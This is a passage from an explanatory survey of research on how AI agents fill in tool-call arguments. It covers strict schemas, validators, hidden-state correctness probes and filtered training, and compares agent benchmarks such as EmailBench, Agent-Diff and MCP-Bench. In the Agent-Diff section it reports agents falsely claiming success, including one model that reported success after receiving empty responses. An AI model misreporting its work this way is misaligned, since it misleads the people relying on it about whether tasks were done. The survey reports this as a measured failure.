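A support article from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, describes an error that strict mode can fix. A tool's schema put a field called `vendor_guid` inside `filters`, which was itself inside `params`. The model sometimes left out the middle layer. With an invented identifier, the wrong and right calls would be:

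```json
{"params": {"vendor_guid": ["v-102"]}}
{"params": {"filters": {"vendor_guid": ["v-102"]}}}
```

The model could get the structure right several times in a row and then get it wrong. A service that ignored unknown fields might return records for every vendor in response to a badly structured call.

LangChain's solution is strict mode, which makes the wrong structure impossible. The developer must also remove default values from the schema, including its nested parts, because strict mode requires the model to include every field. The article gives no failure rate, and even in strict mode the model could still put another vendor's identifier in the right place.

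### Choosing tools in plain language

In *Natural Language Tools* (2025), Johnson, Pain and West take the opposite approach and stop asking for JSON, arguing that a rigid format distracts a model from the task. They prompt the model to think about the request, then list every available tool with YES or NO beside it. An ordinary program reads the list and runs the chosen tools, and a separate step writes the reply.

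In 6,400 trials with ten models, this method raised accuracy from 69.1% to 87.5%. GPT-5 improved from 86% to 92%, and Kimi K2 from 40% to 90%. The trials used only 32 different user messages, in customer service and mental health. The new prompt also told models to think first and consider every tool, so the gain may not come from the format change alone.

None of the tools took arguments, so the results provide no evidence about how well models fill in a complex schema. They address the choice of tool, which IBM's agents already handled well. For the route query, a YES would identify the operation but would not supply the table's identifier or the filter. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a similar system could pass arguments, but they did not test one.

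### Error messages and retries

A program can also check a finished call and send any error back to the model, which then tries again. OpenAI recommends validation, and possibly retries, when a developer cannot use strict mode. Strict mode and validation can both correct a missing field or a wrong type, but a validator can also enforce rules that strict mode doesn't support, such as a numeric limit or a conditional dependency.

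*EnterpriseSynth* tests how well a validator catches bad calls. The researchers planted errors in 44 calls, such as a missing parameter or a wrong type. Their first validator caught only 57% to 80% of them, partly because it skipped parameters defined by reference and fields in the request body. After repairs it caught 43 of the 44, which suggests that developers should test a validator on bad calls as well as good ones. Even the repaired version would accept a negative payment amount. The test measured only detection, because no model received the errors or tried to correct them.

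Most value errors produce no message, because the schema and the service can check whether a value is allowed but not whether it matches what the user asked for. Four mistakes in the route query show the difference between an allowed value and a correct one.

| Mistake | Schema check | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| A string where a list belongs | Rejects the call | Does not receive the call |
| Two filters with the same key | Accepts the call | Rejects the call |
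| The supernet code instead of the subnet code | Accepts the call | Runs the query |
| The identifier of another route table in the account | Accepts the call | Runs the query |

If Yu and colleagues' audit is representative, only about one failed call in 50 would produce a schema error that could prompt a retry. A service's own rules would catch more of the failed calls, but the audit does not show how many.

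An error message also has to explain the problem. A bare "Bad request" caused some of IBM's agents to get stuck in loops. For the second mistake in the table, a useful message would state that each key can appear only once and that several values can share one filter.

### A correctness signal inside the model

A model's internal state might help detect a wrong argument value when neither the schema nor the service can. At every token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. Yu and colleagues built a probe, a small statistical model that uses these numbers to predict whether the next argument value will be right.

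1. They took instructions with known answers and had the model generate several calls for each, without changing the model.
2. For each parameter, they recorded the hidden state just before the model wrote the value.
3. They labelled the value 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not.
4. They fitted a logistic regression, which gives each number in the hidden state a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability.
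5. They repeated this for a range of layers and kept the best, about two-thirds of the way through the network.

In symbols, with hidden state h, weights w and a constant b, the predicted probability that the value will be right is:

r = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The researchers measured the probe by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if two correct values score 0.9 and 0.8 and two wrong ones score 0.85 and 0.3, the correct value scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect probe would give 1.

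The probe's AUC was 0.986, compared with 0.914 for the model's own token probabilities. Results on ParamBench were similar for other models, with AUCs between 0.944 and 0.993 for four sizes of Qwen3 and 0.963 for Llama-3.1-8B. These figures appear to combine easy and hard parameters, so the probe may succeed partly by detecting which parameters the model usually gets wrong.

The probe does not transfer between datasets. On NESTFUL, the AUC fell to 0.770 for Qwen3-8B and 0.711 for Llama-3.1-8B. A developer would have to train a new probe for each set of tools, using calls with known answers. The method also needs access to hidden states, which in practice limits it to open-weight models.

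### Training on filtered calls

Companies often have many user requests but few expert-checked calls. Yu and colleagues used the probe to get more training data from the requests that had no checked calls. They first fine-tuned a model on the checked calls and trained a probe for it. The model then wrote seven calls for each remaining request. The researchers averaged the probe's scores over the parameters in each call and kept the request's highest-scoring call if its average passed a threshold, usually 0.9 or 0.95. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model on both the checked calls and the kept ones.

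They compared several ways of choosing the extra calls on five open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows average exact match, first on all seven benchmarks and then on ParamBench alone.

| Training data | All seven benchmarks | ParamBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 12.1% |
| Checked calls only | 51.6% | 21.2% |
| Plus all the model's own calls | 53.9% | 24.5% |
| Plus those with the highest token probability | 44.2% | 20.8% |
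| Plus those chosen by majority vote | 48.9% | 20.9% |
| Plus those chosen by the probe | 59.6% | 30.3% |

Filtering with the probe gave the best average on both measures. Across the benchmarks, it improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 8 points, compared with 2.3 points from adding all the model's own calls without filtering. Even after this training, the models got about 70% of ParamBench calls wrong.

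The total gain also looks larger than most developers would see, because the untrained scores come from base models, which have not had the usual training to follow instructions and often could not write a well-formed call. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-8B got 31.7% of ParamBench calls right with no further fine-tuning, more than the 28.7% that the base version reached after filtered training. Three filtered training runs on the instruction-tuned version gave scores of 25.9%, 27.7% and 33.8%, so there was no clear gain. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B did improve, from 26.3% to between 33% and 38%. These comparisons are rough because the prompts may have differed before and after training.

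### Choosing among several calls

The probe can also rerank calls after training. The model writes up to 13 calls for the same request, and the probe scores them. The software can then submit the highest-scoring call, combine the highest-scoring values from different calls, or drop low-scoring fields.

On ParamBench and ComplexFuncBench, reranking raised exact match by an average of 4.2 points in models without fine-tuning and 4.6 points after filtered training. Nearly all of the gain was on ParamBench, where trained models improved by 3 to 10 points. They gained about one point on ComplexFuncBench, and the trained Qwen3-8B lost about one point on BFCL with 13 candidates.

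The probe reads the hidden state before the model writes the value, so if two calls are identical up to that point, it gives both values the same score, even if one turns out right and the other wrong. It can tell them apart only if other parts of the text differ, such as the written analysis that ParamBench requests.

With both filtered training and reranking, the base version of Qwen3-8B got 33.1% of ParamBench calls right, while the four frontier models got between 34.5% and 41.3% when given three examples. At the hardest level, Qwen3-8B solved about six of the 52 calls with both methods, up from none.

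### Detecting bad calls after they are written

In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) used a model's hidden states to decide whether to run a finished tool call. Their detector reads the final layer and judges the call as a whole, so it cannot identify which argument is wrong. They tested it on simple tools, such as health and loan calculators, and compared it with asking the model the same question three times and checking whether the calls agreed.

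| Model | Bad calls caught by the detector | Detector warnings that were false | Bad calls caught by asking three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 14% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 29% | 73% |
| Qwen-7B | 62% | 66% | 45% |

The detector's overall accuracy ranged from 73% to 86%. About 83% of Qwen-7B's calls were correct, so approving every call would have been more accurate than the detector, which scored 74%. For the other two models, the detector was 10 to 16 points more accurate than approving every call. Repeated sampling caught more bad calls than the detector in two of the three models and raised almost no false alarms, though it requires extra runs. Healy and colleagues conclude that their method has higher recall than repeated sampling, but they average recall over good and bad calls.

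In a separate test on shopping tools, the detector's AUC for Qwen-7B was about 0.72, far below the figures for Yu and colleagues' probe. Several differences could explain the gap, including the tools, the models and the choice of layer. Yu and colleagues found the strongest signal well before the final layer, and their probe makes a prediction for each parameter instead of one for the whole call.

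### Training from API specifications

Both internal-signal methods need calls with known answers, which a company may not have for a new interface. *EnterpriseSynth* produces training data from the API's specification alone. Claude Sonnet 5 writes requests and matching calls, and a validator removes any that break the specification. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 45 such examples from GitHub, Stripe and Slack, then tested it on other APIs.

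Over five training runs, the model's average accuracy at choosing the right operation rose from 12.5% to 66.2% on Zoom, from 31.2% to 53.7% on DigitalOcean and from 12.5% to 46.3% on Spotify. On 30 requests for the fictional company systems, it rose from 23.3% to 40%, so the model must have learned something general about choosing an operation from a specification.

The evidence for arguments is much weaker. In one run on Zoom, the model chose the right operation for 14 of 16 requests but gave complete, correctly typed arguments for only eight of them. That check did not test whether the values were right. The validator did not test the values in the training examples either, so the model could learn a wrong amount or identifier if it had the right type.

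## Whole-task benchmarks and records from deployed agents

A company needs an agent to finish the whole job, which may take more than one correct call. Agents often fail on benchmarks that score whole office tasks, and many of their runs include calls with wrong arguments. But agents correct some of these errors, and many failures have other causes, such as stopping early. None of the benchmarks below shows exactly how many failures come from misread arguments or outputs.

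### Successful calls and failed tasks

*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 206 tasks in a simulated mailbox with a linked calendar, contacts and to-do list. The mailbox contains 65 invented messages on themes from the public emails of Enron, the failed energy company. Agents have 46 tools and up to 15 rounds to use them. Each run is graded by a program that checks the answer or the final state of the data, by a language model that follows a rubric, or by both. To pass, an agent must score at least 50% and meet every requirement marked as critical.

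The table shows six of the eight configurations that the researchers tested.

| Configuration | Tasks passed | Calls without an API failure | Failed tasks with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.5% | 99.7% | 7 of 137 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 29.6% | 99.7% | 4 of 145 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 28.2% | 96.8% | 10 of 148 |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 27.7% | 94.1% | 5 of 149 |
| o3 | 22.3% | 95.8% | 24 of 160 |
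| GPT-5 | 20.9% | 92.1% | 71 of 163 |

Only three or four of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 1,170 calls failed outright, yet the model failed two-thirds of the tasks. A call can run normally and still fetch the wrong message or apply an incomplete filter. But misreading cannot explain every failure. In 71 of GPT-5's 163 failures, the model never called a tool, so it wrote no arguments and received no outputs.

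Results varied widely by task type. Sonnet passed eight of nine folder tasks but only two of twelve that involved writing to the calendar. Creating an event requires nested objects for the attendees and the time zone, which may have made these calls harder. The simulator also contributed to the failures by dropping fractions of an hour from calendar times, which conflicted with some of the grading rubrics.

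In one failed task, the agent had to sort unread messages into folders in a set order. It moved some messages, listed the mailbox again, created a second set of the same folders and kept reading until it ran out of rounds. The simulator may have caused this failure too. It records an agent's changes in a log but keeps returning the original messages, so an agent that checks its work may see no sign that anything has moved.

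The grading can also be too generous. Singh and colleagues identified 54 tasks that seemed to require a missing tool or access to another user's mailbox. Sonnet passed 26 of these (48%) but only 43 of the other 152 (28%). An agent should not do better on tasks it lacks the means to complete. Lenient grading may partly explain the difference, because a language model was the only grader for 43% of the 54 tasks but only 13% of the rest. The pass rates are rough estimates because Singh and colleagues ran each configuration only once and did not compare the grades with human judgement.

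### Parameter errors and recovery

*Agent-Diff* breaks down errors in more detail. Its 224 tasks use working copies of Box (files), Slack (messages), Linear (project management) and Google Calendar. The shortest solution to a task takes 5.3 calls on average, and in two-thirds of the tasks the agent has to look up identifiers that the request leaves out. The agents write code that calls the web APIs, so they do not fill in tool schemas directly.

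A program compares each service's database before and after the run. The agent passes only if it made every expected change and no others. Without API documentation, the nine models passed between 29% and 76% of the tasks.

The researchers then had Gemini 3 Flash label the errors in about 4,000 runs, half of them with relevant documentation. A run could have several kinds of error.

| Error | All nine models | DeepSeek-V3.2 (best) | Llama 4 Scout (worst) |
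|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 53.6% | 32.0% | 86.5% |
| Misused or invented parameters | 43.3% | 24.1% | 80.9% |
| Other inventions, such as a false report of success | 36.8% | 12.3% | 61.7% |
| Unfinished work | 29.5% | 8.0% | 64.3% |
| Code or format error | 19.6% | 10.2% | 45.4% |
| Wrong API operation | 10.3% | 5.7% | 35.0% |

As in IBM's test, the models usually found the right operation but often had trouble with its parameters. Parameter errors appeared in 43% of runs. The average pass rate was about 60% without documentation and 67% with it, so roughly 37% of runs failed across both conditions. Even if every failed run contained a parameter error, at least 6% of all runs had one and still passed.

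This calculation assumes that Gemini's labels are right. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that language models are poor at explaining why an agent failed. The best model in their tests, GPT-5.1, was only 18% accurate without their diagnostic software. Finding the decisive mistake in a long run is harder than noticing that a call has an invalid parameter, so most of Gemini's labels could still be right. The figure for faulty reasoning is probably less reliable than the one for wrong operations because it depends more on interpretation.

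Agents recovered from some types of error more often than others. With documentation, they recovered from 55% of code and format errors, which usually produce a message they can act on. Every run in which the agent chose the wrong operation failed. Documentation raised the recovery rate for parameter errors by 21 percentage points. For most models, runs scored higher when the agent looked up the correct value and lower when it repeated the same call. Task difficulty may explain part of these differences, because an agent stuck on a hard task is more likely to repeat itself.

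The models' familiarity with the APIs probably raised their scores. In July 2025, Box introduced operations for collecting files into shared hubs, too late for most of the models to have seen them in training. Documentation raised the average score by 19 points on hub tasks and by 3 on other Box tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 32 points on the hub tasks and nothing on the rest. A company's internal API would be as unfamiliar to a model as the hub operations were, so scores on well-known services may overstate how well an agent would do with an internal API.

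On one hub task without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried an older Box feature called collections, received empty responses and reported success anyway. With documentation, it used the hub operations and completed the task.

### Valid calls with poor values

*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) scored the structure of calls separately from their values. It tested 20 models on 104 tasks, using 28 live MCP servers with 250 tools in total. Each task also had ten unnecessary servers connected, which added more than 100 tools to the list. The requests describe a goal without naming the tools. For example, a researcher studying a melanoma mutation asks for influential papers, open clinical trials and reports of serious side effects, all with real identifiers.

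A program checked whether each call followed its schema. OpenAI's o4-mini then rated the parameter values and the result from 1 to 10, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Schema-valid calls | Parameter accuracy | Task fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.3% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| o3 | 99.9% | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.8% | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 98.3% | 0.59 | 0.39 |
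| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.4% | 0.31 | 0.26 |

The strongest models almost always wrote schema-valid calls, but the argument values in those calls were rated much lower. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that few failed calls violate the schema. The judge rated parameter accuracy for the whole run, so a score of 0.75 does not mean that 75% of the arguments were right. The judge worked from a summary of the run and was the same model that wrote the tasks.

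The benchmark provides less evidence about how well models read tool outputs. Some tools return very long results, so the agent software summarises each result before the next round. If the final answer is missing a detail, the summary may have left it out.

Even rare schema errors add up over a long task. GPT-5 made 79 calls per task on average, so a 99.3% validity rate implies about one invalid call for every two tasks. It had up to 20 rounds to correct such errors, which a single-call test does not allow.

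### Why task scores and argument scores disagree

A simple model shows how much recovery matters. Suppose that a task needs n calls, each call is right at the first attempt with probability q, and the agent corrects a share r of its wrong calls. If errors are independent, the chance of finishing the task is:

(q + (1 − q) × r)ⁿ

If a task takes five calls and q is 80%, an agent that never corrects an error succeeds 33% of the time, and one that corrects half of its errors succeeds 59% of the time.

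Argument scores from one benchmark cannot predict task scores on another. The best exact match on ParamBench was 41%. At that rate, an agent that never recovered from a wrong call would complete about 1% of tasks that need five calls, yet most of the models passed at least half of the tasks in *Agent-Diff*. *Agent-Diff* uses more familiar APIs than ParamBench, and its scoring ignores differences in a call that do not affect the result. Its agents can also look up a value or try again after an error.

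An agent can sometimes avoid writing a difficult argument. Instead of putting the filter in the route query, it could list every route in the table and pick out the right ones, but the difficulty would then be in reading a much longer output.

A task score can also hide an error. An agent that queries the wrong route table might still get the right number of routes and pass a check of the final number. In EmailBench, checking that a folder exists does not show that it contains the right messages. The database comparison in *Agent-Diff* detects changes to the wrong record, but not a wrong search that leaves the final state correct.

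### Scores for newer models

Scores on some tool-use benchmarks have risen quickly. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) describes 1,000 tasks on 36 real servers with 220 tools. Most tasks need three to six calls and involve more than one server. Scale AI's *Open Sourcing MCP Atlas* reports that GPT-5 scored 44.5% at the benchmark's launch and that Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 62.3%. By June 2026, CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard* (2026) listed several models at around 83%.

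Other benchmarks leave more room for improvement. Toolathlon gives agents short, vague requests to carry out in real applications, and Agentpedia reports Anthropic's results on it. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports results on APEX-Agents, and Data Science Dojo reports results on AutomationBench.

| Benchmark | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6% |
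| MCP-Atlas | Claude Fable 5 | 83.3% |
| MCP-Atlas | GLM-5.2 | 77.0% |
| Toolathlon | Claude Fable 5 | 61.7% |
| Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.9% |
| APEX-Agents | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.6% |
| APEX-Agents | Claude Fable 5 | 45.0% |
| APEX-Agents | GPT-5.5 | 38.4% |
| AutomationBench | Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% |
| AutomationBench | Claude Fable 5 | 17.1% |

These scores predate the current leading models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which may do much better. On AutomationBench, a single update to Fable nearly doubled its score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for an earlier member of the GPT-6 family, but that benchmark tests operating a computer through its screen, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the model reads tool schemas.

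Small differences between companies' models mean little, because each company runs the benchmark with its own software. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 82.2% on MCP-Atlas in Anthropic's tests. In tests by Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.2, it scored about 78%, which was 0.8 points more than GLM-5.2. Software and settings therefore seem to affect scores by more than the 0.3 points between the top two models.

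None of these scores separates misread arguments from other failures. Most errors in the earlier *MCP-Atlas* results fell into two broad groups. One combined parameter errors with wrong servers and wrong call sequences, and the other covered misunderstandings of the task, such as stopping too soon.

### Succeeding every time

Most of these scores estimate pass@1, how often an agent succeeds on a single attempt. A company that runs the same workflow every day also needs to know whether the agent will keep succeeding. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench measures this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

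If an agent's chance of success on task i is pᵢ and attempts are independent, pass^k is the average of pᵢᵏ over all tasks. Two agents with the same pass@1 can therefore have very different pass^k scores.

| Score | Agent A: 80% chance on every task | Agent B: always completes 80% of tasks, never the rest |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@4 | 99.8% | 80% |
| pass^4 | 41% | 80% |
| pass^8 | 17% | 80% |

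Agent B would suit a company that can avoid giving it the tasks it cannot do. Agent A would be better for searches where a person can pick the best of several results, but worse for sending payments, where every attempt must be correct. A model that sometimes copies the right identifier and sometimes a similar one from the same output will behave more like Agent A.

Princeton's *Provider*, part of a leaderboard on agent reliability, lists separate accuracy and consistency scores for Google's models. On a cleaned version of τ-bench's airline tasks, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro was much more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash (82.1% versus 59.0%) but only slightly more consistent (0.81 versus 0.75). The consistency score differs from pass^k, so it does not show how often either model would succeed eight times in a row.

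Faults in a benchmark can also look like an agent's mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on the original airline tasks and 71.8% on the cleaned version, a larger gain than many new models achieve.

### Difficult users or difficult schemas

*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, a paper presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, blames low scores on the way people talk to agents. It introduced WildToolBench, which has 256 conversations with four tasks each. The researchers, most of them at Tencent, studied real user logs and built the conversations around three habits:

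- Users combine several simple requests, such as finding popular films and making a slide about them.
- They leave out information that they or the agent mentioned earlier.
- They switch between tasks, explanations and small talk.

None of the 57 models completed more than 15% of the conversations, largely because a conversation counts only if all four of its tasks are right. The best model, a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0, got 61% of the individual tasks right. If the tasks were independent, it would get all four right 14% of the time, and it actually scored 14.5%. GPT-5 got 49% of tasks right, for which the same calculation gives 5.8%, and it scored 5.9%.

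The researchers' explanation has support in the data. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 62% on the first task in a conversation to 39% on the fourth, and the best model's fell from 78% to 50%. Each conversation uses one set of tools throughout, so more complex schemas are unlikely to explain the decline. Omitted information is a more plausible cause, because later tasks depend more on what came before.

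But difficult schemas can cause failures even when the user's request is clear. On ParamBench, frontier models made at least one mistake in most calls, even when they were given explicit instructions and the right tool. WildToolBench uses ordinary public APIs and averages about two steps per task, so its results cannot show that complex enterprise schemas are harmless.

The two difficulties also overlap. When a user says "the same hotel as before", the model has to find the hotel's identifier earlier in the conversation, much as it does in cross-call derivation. If the schema is complex, the model has to infer more values from the limited information a vague user provides.

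Some of the scores on WildToolBench may reflect a model's habits more than its ability. GPT-5 was the best of the 20 models on MCP-Bench, but on WildToolBench it scored lower than GPT-4o and ToolACE2-8B, a small specialised model. GPT-5 did especially badly on tasks where it should have asked the user for clarification, getting only 32% right. Wang, Shi and colleagues showed that changing the prompt can make a model ask far more often.

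### Model-written calls and model judges

In *Agent Seer*, researchers at Apple had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite read the tool definitions of seven MCP servers, invent user requests and write the calls that would fulfil them. The paper's argument scores come from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rated the calls. No agent carried out the tasks and the researchers never ran the tools, so the scores don't measure performance on whole tasks.

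Only 42% of the 391 records got a perfect score for arguments. The most common argument fault was a wrong value, which was the main fault in 223 records. Calls to tools that don't exist were rare, at 3 of 893. The Git tools, which average 11.2 parameters, had the lowest argument scores. The parameter `ref` appears in seven of these tools with several meanings, including where to start a list of commits and what to compare a change against.

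The researchers repeated the ratings with a judge from another company, a Qwen model. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.79, and wrong values were by far the most common argument problem in both sets of ratings. The ratings therefore do not depend on one family of models. But neither judge had a human-checked reference answer, so both could be wrong even where they agree.

The method may also create some of the errors it counts. Gemini writes all the calls in a scenario before it invents any tool outputs, so it has to make up any value that should come from an earlier output. The low scores for Git fit other evidence that models have trouble filling in parameters when a tool has many optional ones. But the 42% applies only to test cases that one small model invented, and doesn't estimate how often agents get their arguments right.

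### Evidence from agents in use

These studies contain little direct evidence from agents in everyday use. Singh and colleagues chose EmailBench's topics partly from data on what people asked a deployed prototype to do, and they turned some of the prototype's failures into test cases, but their error rates come from the simulation. ParamBench reuses some steps from real investigations, but its published scores measure how other models handle those steps. Petrova and colleagues studied logs from working agents but did not measure whether the agents passed correct arguments.

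Composio's *Claude Opus 5 vs Fable 5* tested agents on real accounts, which is closer to actual use than a simulation. Claude Fable 5 completed 21 of 23 scenarios and Claude Opus 5 completed 20. Both failed one that involved a ledger of refunds. The test is too small to rank the models, and Composio has a commercial interest in showing that its tools work. The scenarios were also prepared in advance, unlike everyday users' requests.

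An ordinary error log would not fill this gap. If Sonnet's run on EmailBench had been a real deployment, the log would have shown three or four failed calls out of 1,170, with no sign that two-thirds of the tasks had failed. To find value errors, a company would have to sample the successful calls and compare them with what users had asked for.
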